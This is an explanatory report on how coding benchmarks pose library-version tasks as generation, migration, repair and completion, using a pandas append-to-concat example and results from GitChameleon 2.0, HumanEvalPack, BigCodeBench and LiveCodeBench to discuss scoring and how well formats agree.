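# Task formats in code benchmarks: writing, updating, repairing and completing code as libraries change

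## What a coding benchmark gives a model, and how library updates break code

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, AI systems that learn from large collections of text and code and can write programs. In *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025) counted 273 software engineering benchmarks since 2014. Of these, 34.4% concern writing code and 15.4% concern repair and maintenance.

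Some of these benchmarks test how well a model can keep a program working as the libraries it uses change. A library is a package of ready-made code that other programs call. Its application programming interface (API) is the set of functions, classes and parameters it offers them. Changes to the API can break programs that depend on it, and someone then has to adapt them. Benchmark designers can turn this job into several kinds of task, each requiring different work from the model. They can describe the program and ask for it from scratch, show the old program and ask for an update, show a crash and ask for a fix, or leave a hole in the code and ask for the missing piece.

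### The parts of a task

Every task has an input, an expected output, an environment and a scoring rule. *GitChameleon* (Islah, Gehring and colleagues, 2024) includes a task short enough to show all four. It is based on a change in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, whose developers advised users of version 1.25.0 to replace `np.alltrue` with `np.all`. The input is an instruction to write a function that checks whether every element of an array is true, plus a few lines of starter code. The expected output is `np.all(arr)`. The environment is a Python installation with the right version of NumPy, which Islah and colleagues set up with venv, a tool that keeps a project's libraries separate from others on the computer. The scoring rule is a test that runs the finished function on the array `[1, 1, 1, 1]` and compares the result with that of `np.all`.

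Whether a model's code passes a test can depend on the library version installed in the test environment. In NumPy 1.25.0, `np.alltrue` was deprecated, meaning that it still worked but the library's maintainers advised against using it and might remove it. A model that wrote the old call would trigger a warning, return the right value and pass this test. If the environment had a NumPy version without `np.alltrue`, the same model could give the same answer to the same instruction and the code would crash.

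Benchmark designers usually score a model's code with hidden tests, which the model is not given. Some also supply a visible test that the model can use to check its work before the hidden tests run.

### Version numbers, pins and kinds of change

The running example below comes from pandas, a Python library for working with tables of data, called DataFrames. A pandas version number has three parts, major, minor and patch, so 2.0.0 starts major version 2. Under pandas' *Policies*, only major releases should contain breaking changes, which make code written for an earlier version fail or behave differently. A minor release may deprecate a behaviour, but that behaviour keeps working, with a warning, until the next major release. Version numbers are only a guide to what will break, since the pandas developers call their scheme a "loose variant" of the standard convention and concede that telling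 a bug fix from a breaking change is "a judgement call".

Many projects protect themselves from breaking updates by pinning, which means requiring one exact version of a library. In Python, a project can do this with a line such as `pandas==1.5.3` in its requirements file. *Repeatable Installs*, part of the manual for Python's standard package installer, pip, explains that pinning guards against bugs and incompatibilities in newer releases. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) points out that large codebases often pin hundreds of packages and seldom upgrade them. The target version, which is the one the model's code must work with, can therefore be years older than the latest release, so always using the newest API can break the code.

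Islah and colleagues sort library changes into four kinds: a new function name, a change in arguments, a change in behaviour, and a new feature. pandas' *What's new in 2.0.0 (April 3, 2023)* (2023) has examples of all four.

The simplest change is a renamed function. Version 2.0.0 of pandas dropped `iteritems` in favour of `items`, so code that uses the old name stops with an error, which a search-and-replace fixes. Changed arguments can take more thought. The function `read_csv`, which loads a table from a file, used to accept `date_parser`, but the developers deprecated it in favour of `date_format`. A programmer can't just swap the names, because `date_parser` took a function and `date_format` takes a pattern for the date.

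Changed behaviour is the worst kind of break, because the code may keep running. For example, before version 2.0, pandas inferred the format of each date in a list separately, so it read `13-01-2000` as 13 January and `12-01-2000` as 1 December. Since 2.0, it infers the format from the first date and applies it to the rest, so the second date becomes 12 January. The call is the same in both versions, and neither raises an error.

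A new feature causes failures only when code that uses it runs on an older version of the library. Pandas 2.0.0 added an argument called `dtype_backend` to several functions, and code that uses it will fail in a project pinned to an earlier version. Islah and colleagues give the example of `torch.special`, a set of mathematical functions added in version 1.10 of the machine-learning library PyTorch. If the target version is older than that, the model has to get the same result from another library.

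Deprecation doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat it as a separate kind of change, alongside modification and addition. It may be better to treat it as a stage that a name or an argument goes through before it is removed. During that stage the old call and the new one both work, and whether the old one counts as a mistake depends on who is scoring.

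### Why models mix versions up

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in 2022 was trained on almost no code written for pandas 2.0, so it can only use the old API unless the prompt contains the new one. Ashik and colleagues say the model's knowledge goes stale as the library changes.

Changes from before the cutoff cause a different problem, because the training data includes both the old API and the new one, and the model can produce either. Cipollone and colleagues attribute this difficulty to training, which combines code and documentation from many versions in a single set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) with no explicit mechanism for separating them by period. They use "anachronistic" for the resulting errors, where the code is valid for some version of the library but not the one requested.

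The pandas method `append`, which adds rows to the end of a table, shows how this can happen. It worked without a deprecation warning through version 1.3. Version 1.4.0 deprecated it and recommended `pandas.concat` instead, and version 2.0.0 removed it. Tutorials, forum answers and projects from all three periods are still online, and a line such as `df.append(row)` doesn't show when it was written. A model trained on all of this material may well write `append` because it appears so often in the training data.

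### One change in four formats

Here is a function that works with pandas 1.5.3. It takes a table `df` and a new row, given as a dictionary of column names and values, and returns the table with the row added and its rows numbered from 0.

```python
import pandas as pd

def add_row(df, row):
    return df.append(row, ignore_index=True)
```

And here is a version that works with pandas 2.0.0:

```python
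import pandas as pd

def add_row(df, row):
    return pd.concat([df, pd.DataFrame([row])], ignore_index=True)
```

Islah and colleagues classify the change from `append` to `concat` as a name change, but more than the name changed. `append` was a method of the table, whereas `concat` is a library function that takes a list of objects to join. According to the pandas documentation, `append` accepted a table, a Series (a single labelled column or row), a dictionary or a list of these, while `concat` accepts only tables and Series. The new code therefore needs the extra `pd.DataFrame([row])` to turn the dictionary into a one-row table first.

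The distinction between formats used from here on starts from Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, who separate tasks that begin with an instruction in ordinary language from tasks that begin with existing code. In instruction-based generation the model gets a description and writes new code:

```text
Write a function add_row(df, row) that returns the table df with
one more row at the end. The row is a dictionary from column names
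to values. Number the rows of the result from 0.
Use pandas 2.0.0.
```

import pandas as pd

def add_row(df, row):
```

The word `append` appears nowhere, and neither does any hint that something has changed. The only clue is the version number.

In code updating, also called migration, the model gets code that works with one version and must make it work with another:

```text
This function works with pandas 1.5.3. Change it so that it works
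with pandas 2.0.0 and returns the same result.

import pandas as pd

def add_row(df, row):
    return df.append(row, ignore_index=True)
```

In code repair, the model gets code that fails, usually with the error message. In the message below, dots replace the line of the program that calls `add_row` and, further down, lines from inside pandas.

```text
This program fails with pandas 2.0.0. Fix it.

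import pandas as pd

def add_row(df, row):
    return df.append(row, ignore_index=True)

stock = pd.DataFrame({"fruit": ["pear"], "price": [200]})
stock = add_row(stock, {"fruit": "grape", "price": 300})

Traceback (most recent call last):
  ...
  File "stock.py", line 4, in add_row
    return df.append(row, ignore_index=True)
  ...
AttributeError: 'DataFrame' object has no attribute 'append'.
Did you mean: '_append'?
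```

This error occurs in practice. Built In's *How to Fix AttributeError* explains the first sentence of the message, and a note on the Japanese programming site Qiita, *3.pandas 2.0以降のエラーについて*, reproduces the message with its closing question. Recent versions of Python add that question when they find a similar name. The suggestion is poor because the name's leading underscore marks it, by Python convention, as internal to the library, and the message doesn't mention `concat`, the replacement that the pandas developers recommend.

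In code completion the model gets unfinished code and supplies the missing part, marked here with a line:

```text
# requires: pandas==2.0.0
import pandas as pd

def add_row(df, row):
    return ________, ignore_index=True)
```

Both the old call, `df.append(row`, and the new one, `pd.concat([df, pd.DataFrame([row])]`, fit this gap. If the designer leaves out the first line, the prompt doesn't show which version the code is for.

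The formats overlap. The instruction above ends in an unfinished function, so it looks like completion, but it also describes what the code should do. In pure completion, the model has to infer that from the surrounding code.

This example can't show whether a model takes the version into account, because a model that always wrote `pd.concat` would pass for both old and new target versions. When the developers of the charting library Plotly replaced `append` in May 2023, alexcjohnson (2023) noted in *Px pandas2* that `pd.concat` had been available since at least pandas 0.13. To test whether a model considers the version, a designer needs a change where the right answer for one version is wrong for another.

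### Six steps of adapting code

Adapting code to a library change can be divided into six steps: noticing that the library has changed, locating the affected code, knowing the new API, writing the new call, preserving the program's behaviour, and checking the result. We made this list for this report; it does not come from any benchmark. For each of the four prompts above, the table shows whether the format leaves a step to the model ("model") or the prompt already contains the answer ("given").

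| Step | Instruction-based generation | Code updating | Code repair | Code completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a change | Model | Partly given: two version numbers | Given: the error | Model |
| Locate the affected code | Does not arise | Model | Mostly given: the line number | Given: the gap |
| Know the new API | Model | Model | Model | Model |
| Write the call | Model | Model | Model | Model |
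| Preserve behaviour | Given as a description | Model, from working code | Model, from broken code | Partly given: the surrounding code |
| Check the result | Model, if it can run code | Model, if it can run code | Model, if it can run code | Model, if it can run code |

An error message shows that the code has a fault, and often where, but only for one fault at a time, because Python stops at the first line that fails. If the program called `append` in five other places, the message would list none of them. A benchmark built from crashes will also tend to leave out silent changes, like the one to date parsing, because they raise no error. A failing test could expose a silent change, but its message might point to the wrong value in the test and not to the line that produced it.

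Finding the relevant code is trivial in a one-line function, but it can be most of the work in a repository (the full collection of a project's files) with thousands of lines. The difficulty of a task therefore depends on the size of its input as well as its format.

Updated code must preserve the old behaviour as well as run. If the row is a Series instead of a dictionary, the obvious rewrite, `pd.concat([df, row], ignore_index=True)`, runs without an error but returns the wrong table. pandas treats the Series as a column and stacks its values under a new heading. The documented fix is to turn the Series into a one-row table first. A programmer who has the old code can run both versions and compare the results. The instruction format doesn't include the old code, so preserving its behaviour depends on how complete the description is.

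The bottom row of the table depends on the model's tools, not the task format. A model that answers once and can't run anything has no way to check its work in any of the four formats. A coding agent, a model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps, can check its work in all of them if the right library version is installed. Designers can change other rows too. Ashik and colleagues include a description of the change and the API's documentation in their prompts, which does most of the third step for the model.

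### How benchmarks score an answer

Execution-based scoring runs the model's code against tests. For `add_row`, a test might add a grape to a table that holds only a pear and check that the result has two rows, numbered 0 and 1, with the right prices. Any solution that produces that table passes, which is the method's great strength but also a weakness. A model that followed Python's suggestion and wrote `df._append(row, ignore_index=True)` would pass on pandas 2.0.0 too, though no maintainer should want a call to an internal method in their project.

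Text-similarity scoring compares the text of the answer with a reference and runs nothing. Take `pd.concat([df, new])` as the reference, where `new` is a second table, and two possible answers:

- `pd.concat((df, new))`, which has round brackets where the reference has square ones and gives the same result;
- `pd.append([df, new])`, which calls a function that pandas does not have.

Exact match gives credit only when the answer is identical to the reference, so both answers score zero. A benchmark may instead compare only part of the line, such as the function name, in which case `concat` is right and `append` is wrong.

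Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. It is 2 for the working answer and 6 for the broken one, so it ranks them correctly here, but it doesn't always. In a NumPy version without `np.alltrue`, a program that calls it crashes, even though the name is only four deletions away from the correct `np.all`.

BLEU, a measure first developed for machine translation, counts how many short runs of words in the answer also occur in the reference. It normally uses runs of one to four words, takes the geometric mean of the four proportions, and lowers the score of answers that are too short. If every name and punctuation mark counts as a word, the working answer scores 0.39 and the broken one 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1. The broken answer differs from the reference in only one word out of ten, so it scores higher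 than the working answer, which differs in two words that interrupt more of the runs.

Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves in one attempt. If 40 answers out of 100 pass their tests, pass@1 is 40%. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers often draw several and average the results. Islah and colleagues use the general form, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With n answers to a task, of which c are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. If two answers out of five are correct, pass@1 for that task is 0.4 and pass@3 is 0.9. These figures differ only because of the number of attempts, so a pass@10 from one benchmark is not comparable with a pass@1 from another.

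## General coding benchmarks that pose one problem in several ways

The four `add_row` prompts differ in what they give the model, but one example can't show how much that affects scores. Several general coding benchmarks, which don't involve library versions, provide better evidence. They pose the same programming problem in different formats, so a difference in score can't come from a harder problem.

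### HumanEval and HumanEvalPack

Most of this work goes back to HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The model gets a function's signature (its name and arguments) and its docstring, a note in the function describing what it does. It then continues the code, which has to pass that problem's tests (7.7 on average). Like the `add_row` instruction, the prompt is both an instruction and code to complete, so a HumanEval score doesn't measure following instructions separately from completing code.

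Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of HumanEval's problems with one attempt at each. Recent models score close to 100%, according to Koohestani and colleagues, who also found mistakes in the benchmark. For example, one docstring gives 15 as the median of six numbers whose median is 8. HumanEval is now useful mainly as material for building other benchmarks.

*OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced HumanEvalPack, which poses the 164 HumanEval problems as writing, fixing and explaining tasks in six programming languages. For fixing, the team inserted a bug by hand into each correct solution, so that the code still ran but returned a wrong result. The model received the faulty function and its tests, but not the docstring. For explaining, the model described a correct function in words and then had to rebuild it from that description,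 so the team could score the explanation by running the rebuilt code.

On the same set of Python problems, GPT-4 scored 86.6% on writing code, 47.0% on fixing it and 64.6% on explaining it. The gaps are large, but the formats also give the model different information, since the fixing task replaces the docstring with tests. Some of the low scores occur because models don't follow the format. StarCoder, an open model, scored 33.6% on writing and zero on explaining because it produced code when the task called for prose.

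The ranking of the models also changed with the task. Averaged over the six languages, WizardCoder scored higher than Muennighoff and colleagues' OctoCoder at writing code (40.1% to 35.5%) but lower at fixing it (25.7% to 27.0%). This is probably because OctoCoder's training data included real code changes, about a fifth of them bug fixes. These figures are dated, like all the pre-2025 results in this section, but newer studies show the same pattern.

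### BigCodeBench: a long docstring or a short request

BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python tasks that use a wide range of libraries. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) describes two versions of each task. The Complete version has a detailed docstring with parameter types, usage examples and notes, and the Instruct version shortens this to a brief request like one a person might type.

Models do worse with BigCodeBench's short requests (Instruct) than with its longer ones (Complete). *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that BigCodeBench's developers measured an average drop of 8.5%. *Conv-to-Bench* (dos Santos, Castro and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 48.8% on Complete and 40.4% on Instruct for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. The two versions differ in how much detail they give, as well as in whether they ask the model to complete code or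 follow instructions. BigCodeBench's developers note that the short version leaves out parameter definitions, guidance on errors and worked examples. If a test expects a particular error and the request doesn't mention it, the model has to guess.

The two versions rank models in much the same order. dos Santos and colleagues compared the ranking from their own benchmark with both, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. It was 1.000 for Instruct and 0.943 for Complete. For n models without ties, the formula is

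ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The p-values that dos Santos and colleagues report fit a comparison of six models, and with six models a single swap between neighbours gives exactly 0.943. If both comparisons used the same six, Complete and Instruct disagree about one neighbouring pair and nothing else. However, the study's models ranged from CodeLlama-7B, released in 2023, to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and almost any coding test would put models that far apart in a similar order.

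### BigCodeBench tasks as repairs

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) turns BigCodeBench tasks into repair tasks by adding a faulty program to the original description. The faulty programs come from several sources, including correct solutions in which people made one to four small edits, and failed attempts by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The table gives the percentage of 127 tasks solved. In the repair columns, the model also received output from the failed tests.

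| Model | Writing from scratch | Repairing human-made bugs | Repairing gpt-oss-20b's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.5 | 67.7 | 50.4 |
| o4-mini | 48.0 | 70.9 | 49.6 |
| Sonnet | 48.0 | 81.1 | 44.9 |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet ties with o4-mini at writing code, leads it by ten points on human-made bugs and trails it by almost five on the other model's errors. Each task counts for 0.8 points, so the lead, at 13 tasks, is more convincing than the deficit, at six.

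On individual tasks, Sonnet's ability to write a program was only a modest guide to whether it could repair a broken version. Choi and colleagues had a third set of bugs, in which people had edited a language model's failed program without making it correct. In this set, Sonnet failed to repair 41.0% of the tasks it could write from scratch, and repaired 43.9% of those it could not write.

The contents of the prompt also made a large difference. On gpt-oss-20b's errors, Sonnet scored 44.9% with the test output and 13.4% without it, compared with 48.0% when it was given no program at all. The faulty code seems to have hurt more than it helped, perhaps partly because the prompt told the model to stay reasonably close to it, which is bad advice when the whole approach is wrong.

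The studies disagree on whether repairing code is easier or harder than writing it, and the answer seems to depend more on the bug than on the task format. In *Large Language Models for Programming* (2026), models did better at solving competition problems from scratch than at fixing a user's attempt with minimal changes, and the gap was largest for the weaker models. In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026), every model did worst at writing, and most did best at correcting syntax errors. A syntax error is usually a small local fault, whereas a failed competition entry may use the wrong algorithm.

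### LiveCodeBench: four tasks from contest problems

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and built four tasks from them:

- In code generation, the model writes a program from the problem statement.
- In self-repair, it gets its own failed program back with the error or a failing test, and tries again.
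- In code execution, it reads a program and predicts the output for a given input. This task has 479 items from 85 of the problems.
- In test output prediction, it sees the problem statement and an input, but no program, and works out the correct output. This one has 442 items from 181 problems.

The last two cover only part of the problem set, so the comparison with writing is looser than in HumanEvalPack.

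GPT-4o scored 41.9% on writing code, 49.1% after self-repair and 68.9% on test output prediction. On code execution, it scored 39.1% when it answered directly and 91.0% when it reasoned step by step, a larger difference than between any two of the other three formats.

Jain and colleagues found that scores in every pair of formats correlated at more than 0.88 across the models. The correlation was highest between writing and self-repair, at 0.98, and was 0.89 between writing and code execution. This looks like strong evidence that the formats measure much the same thing.

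The 0.98 is less impressive than it looks because the self-repair score also counts programs that were right the first time. Claude 3 Sonnet's 28.9% on self-repair, for example, includes the 25.0% it scored on writing. A fairer measure of repair is the share of failed programs that the model then fixed. GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 33.9% and 33.0% on writing, and 35.6% and 40.7% after self-repair. GPT-4 therefore fixed about 3% of its failures and Gemini about 11%, a fourfold difference, although their self-repair scores are only about five points apart.

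### The case for one general ability

Strong agreement between formats suggests that models differ mainly in one general coding ability, which every format measures with some noise. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) defines this ability as a hidden factor that explains why scores on different programming tasks rise and fall together. If this factor explained nearly all the differences between models' scores, benchmark designers could use whichever format was easiest to build, because all of them would rank models alike.

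Studies of language models in general give this view some support. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. This method looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain many correlated scores. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The benchmarks were not all about coding, so the figure can't be applied directly to coding formats.

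A shared factor may also reflect model size rather than a single skill. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis that found three factors, the largest of which correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Larger models tend to be better at most things, so two unrelated skills can rise together across a set of models just because both improve with size.

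Some coding skills are more closely linked than others. In *CoCo-Bench* (2025), models' rankings on code generation correlated at 0.94 and 0.84 with their rankings on two tests of code understanding, while the link between understanding code and reviewing it was weaker. *VIBEPASS* (2026) found that models' success at finding inputs that expose a bug correlated at 0.794 with their success at repair, while their ability to produce valid inputs barely predicted repair success. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that models good at coding a solution also tended to be good at explaining it, but were less consistently good at writing test cases.

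### Why a high correlation can hide differences between close models

A correlation depends on which models are in the sample as well as on the tests. Suppose that a model's score in each format is the sum of a general ability and a separate part that belongs to that format alone. Let G be the standard deviation of general ability across the models, and S the standard deviation of the format-specific part. If the parts are independent and S is the same in both formats, the correlation between formats is

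r = G² / (G² + S²).

If S is 5 points and G is 15, as it might be in a mixed set of weak and strong models, r is 225/250, or 0.90. If the models are closer together and G is only 5, r falls to 25/50, or 0.50. The formats are the same and the format-specific skills are as large as before, but they now account for half of the variation because the models differ less in everything else.

Jain and colleagues' LiveCodeBench results follow this pattern. Twelve of the models scored between 20% and 30% on writing and also have a score for test output prediction. Among those twelve, the published scores for the two formats have a correlation of about 0.59, compared with more than 0.88 for the full set, though twelve models are too few for a precise estimate. Mistral Large, for example, scored slightly lower than Claude 3 Sonnet on writing (24.0% to 25.0%) but much higher on test output prediction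 (46.5% to 34.1%).

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found the same effect outside coding. It measured how well models count the items in a list when the list is written in different ways. Among sixteen models of widely differing capacity, 76.6% of the variation came from the model and 5.6% from the way the list was written. Among six models closer in capacity, the shares were 38.5% and 29.8%.

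Shibaev and colleagues accept that benchmarks can tell strong models from weak ones but argue that they have trouble ranking models of similar ability. They took methods from Django, a Python framework for building websites, and turned them into writing, completion and repair tasks. Qwen3-32B scored 23.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of real bug reports, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 7.0%. Qwen3-32B was also slightly better at writing Django methods, at 67.4% to 64.1%. But when given the first half of a method to finish, it scored 43.5% and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 60.2%. Someone choosing between the two for code completion by their SWE-bench scores would have picked the weaker model for that task.

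The general-ability view therefore works well for sorting models into broad tiers, but it is a much weaker reason to ignore format when two models perform similarly, as they usually do when someone is choosing between them.

### Training on one format

Scores on two formats may correlate because of a third factor, such as model size, so the correlation can't show whether the formats draw on the same skill. Training experiments test this more directly. If writing and repairing code were one ability, training a model on one should improve its performance on the other.

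Training a model on one task format usually doesn't improve its scores on others. Choi and colleagues trained a small model to write programs, which raised its writing score from 21.7% to 31.8%. Its repair score stayed the same on one of the four sets of bugs and fell on the other three. Shibaev and colleagues trained two models on each of their three Django formats separately. Every model improved on the format it was trained on. When they tested the models on the other two formats and on LiveCodeBench, 13 of the 18 scores fell and five rose. After training on completion, the larger model's completion score rose from 60.2% to 74.7%, while its repair score fell from 47.4% to 24.5%.

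These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every format measures the same skill, but they don't prove that the skills are separate. Shibaev and colleagues used one fairly simple training recipe and one attempt per task, and they attribute some of the worst drops to a model that had learned the output format too rigidly. Broader training might carry over better.

*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compared models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. After the training, most were better at completing code with a docstring to guide them but worse at filling a gap from the surrounding code alone. The chat version of a model may therefore score lower on completion benchmarks than the version it came from.

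*DevBench* (2026), which sorts coding tasks by the knowledge they need, provides the finding most relevant to library updates. Across nine models and six programming languages, scores on API usage correlated only weakly with scores on understanding what code is for (0.16) and on continuing a pattern (0.17), while the last two correlated with each other at 0.74. DevBench's developers attribute the low figures to library-specific knowledge, but caution that correlations between category averages are not a formal model of ability. If they are right, a good score on a general benchmark is weak evidence of how well a model knows a particular library. Misra and colleagues also examined this question by comparing GitChameleon 2.0 with other coding benchmarks.

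## GitChameleon 2.0: writing new code for a stated library version

GitChameleon 2.0 uses instruction-based generation and also requires the code to work with the library version named in the prompt. Misra and colleagues call this version-conditioned generation.

The benchmark has 328 Python problems on 26 libraries, up from 116 problems on 11 libraries in the first GitChameleon. The team picked libraries with more than 1,000 GitHub stars and detailed release notes, searched the notes for changes that users would notice, and wrote a problem around each one. This took about 350 hours. Each problem has a statement, starter code, a target version, a Python version and a list of any other packages it needs. It also has a reference solution, one visible test and a set of hidden tests. A model's score is the share of problems on which its code passes the hidden tests.

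People wrote the problems and the visible tests, but Zencoder, a coding agent that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, wrote most of the hidden tests. The team corrected its mistakes with GPT-4o and by hand. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are also among the models evaluated. Their scores don't stand out, so there is no obvious sign that this helped them, but a cleaner design would not have evaluated models that helped create the tests.

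### The violin plot problem

One problem concerns seaborn, a Python library for statistical charts. A violin plot shows the distribution of data as a smooth outline, and the bandwidth setting controls how smooth it is. Older versions of seaborn had a single argument for this, `bw`. Version 0.13.0 deprecated it in favour of `bw_method`, which selects the rule for calculating the bandwidth, and `bw_adjust`, which scales the result. The problem specifies version 0.13.0, and the model must write a function that draws a violin plot with the bandwidth scaled to 1.5. The answer from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, is below, followed by one that uses the new API.

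```python
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)         # GPT-4o-mini
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw_adjust=1.5)  # new API
```

GPT-4o-mini's answer failed because the test checks for the old `bw` argument and stops with a message that `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` should replace it. Seaborn 0.13.0 itself still accepts `bw`, with a warning. The test for the `np.alltrue` problem has no such check, so a model isn't penalized there for using an old API that still works.

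### Why the versions are old

The target versions date from 2014 to 2023, mostly from 2021 to 2023. Misra and colleagues chose them to fall inside the training period of most of the models. They contrast this with benchmarks of code evolution, in which a model must usually update code to a version that was not in its training data.

The training data for a model probably included both APIs for these older versions, so a failure suggests that the model couldn't pick the right one for the version in the prompt. The paper calls this "control and disambiguation". On an unseen version, a model may fail simply because it lacks the information.

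A release can fall inside a model's training period and still be rare in its training data. In the first GitChameleon, Islah and colleagues found that average scores were much lower for library versions from 2023 than for those from 2019, and suggested that the models had seen less code for the recent ones. In GitChameleon 2.0, the release year made little difference for most of the systems tested. Newer models have had more time to absorb code from 2021 to 2023, which would explain the change.

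For example, two problems require code for a Bessel function, a standard function in physics and engineering. In both, the model is told to use the implementation in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, if the target release has one, and another library if it doesn't.

- For PyTorch 1.9.0, which lacks the function, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took it from SciPy, a library for scientific computing, and passed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro added a comment that PyTorch 1.9.0 has the function. Its code checked for the function and, when it was missing, raised an error instead of turning to another library, so it failed every test.
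- For PyTorch 1.10, which has it, Zencoder searched the web three times without finding confirmation. It then wrote the function from scratch, using an approximation that was too rough for large inputs, and failed.

SciPy would have given the right values in both cases, so a model that always used it could pass both problems without knowing anything about PyTorch's history, just as a model that always wrote `pd.concat` would pass the `add_row` task for old and new pandas. Other problems are stricter. In LightGBM 3.0.0, a function that decodes text is called `decode_string`, and an agent's code crashed because it called `decode` instead.

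Some failures have little to do with versions. On another PyTorch problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro called `log_cdf`, a method that other libraries have but PyTorch's normal distribution does not. Misra and colleagues concede that they don't separate logic errors from version errors. They did count the steps in the reference solutions that involve some logic of their own, and most solutions have fewer than five such steps. A typical problem should therefore depend more on knowing the library than on working out an algorithm.

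### Scores

The table gives the percentage of problems that each of ten models solved under three conditions. In the first column, each model answered once from the problem statement and starter code. The other two columns add retrieved documentation and a repair step, both explained below. A dash means the paper gives no score.

| Model | One attempt | With documentation | After a repair step |
|---|---|---|---|
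| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.2 | – | – |
| o1 | 51.2 | – | 57.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 52.1 | 64.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.2 | – | 70.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.2 | 48.8 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.1 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.8 | 37.8 | 67.7 |

The leading models in the 2025 preprint all score between 48% and 51%, too close for the benchmark to rank them. With 328 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Any two models both pass or both fail roughly 70% to 84% of the problems. If they agree on 75%, the difference between their scores also has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a gap smaller than about 5.5 points could easily be chance. The four-point lead of Gemini 3 Flash, which the 2026 publication added, is within that range.

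The 2026 paper reports few other new results. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from China, solved 43.6% of the problems. In Mini-SWE Agent, a simple open-source harness (the software that lets a model work as an agent), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 54.0% and GPT-5 Mini solved 36.3%. Much stronger models have come out since, so the figure of about 50% describes the models of 2025.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's score by more than the gap between most of these models. When Misra and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, without changing the information about the library, o1 fell from 51.2% to 41.2% and GPT-4.1-mini from 44.2% to 24.1%, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose from 40.8% to 46.6%. GPT-4o scored 25.0% on the original GitChameleon and 49.1% on GitChameleon 2.0, but the problems, tests and prompts all changed between the two versions, so the effect of each change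 is unknown.

### A weak link with other benchmarks

Misra and colleagues compared models' scores on GitChameleon 2.0 with their scores on SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports, and LiveCodeBench, which uses programming contest problems. Spearman's correlation was 0.550 with SWE-bench and only 0.214 with LiveCodeBench. Both correlations should be high if version-conditioned generation draws mostly on general coding ability. These figures suggest that skill at contest problems is a poor predictor of whether a model will use the right version of a library.

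However, the comparison covers only 12 models. With so few, a correlation of 0.214 is consistent with a true value between about −0.4 and 0.7, and 0.550 with one between about zero and 0.85. These ranges overlap too much to show that SWE-bench is the better predictor, though that would make sense, because fixing bugs in real projects also means working with particular library versions.

The first GitChameleon supports the same conclusion. Islah and colleagues found that its scores had correlations of 0.37 with HumanEval, 0.50 with EvalPlus (HumanEval with more tests), and 0.36 with the hard tasks in BigCodeBench. These are well below the correlations of 0.88 and above that Jain and colleagues found between LiveCodeBench's own formats. DevBench also showed a weak link between API usage and other coding skills. None of these studies is strong evidence alone, but they all suggest that knowing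 a library's versions is partly separate from being good at code.

### Adding documentation

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. GitChameleon 2.0 collected 536 documents, one to three per problem, and gave the model the three that best matched each problem. GPT-4.1's score rose from 48.5% without documentation to 58.5% with it. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score with documentation, 59.4%, and ranks first on the benchmark's project page. It has no published score without documentation.

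The paper's text reports that documentation improves scores by up to ten percentage points, but its tables show a larger gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 38.1% to 55.2%. GPT-4o gained only three points and GPT-4.1-nano four. Misra and colleagues argue that small models make less use of documentation. That holds within the GPT-4.1 family, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gained far more than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

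GitChameleon 2.0 also concludes that the benchmark stays hard even with access to the documentation, since more than 40% of the problems remain unsolved. This goes a little too far, because by the paper's own figures the search found only about half of the relevant documents, so the model may never have had the right page for many of the unsolved problems. However, the search was easier in one respect than a developer's web search, because every document in the collection was relevant to at least one problem in the benchmark.

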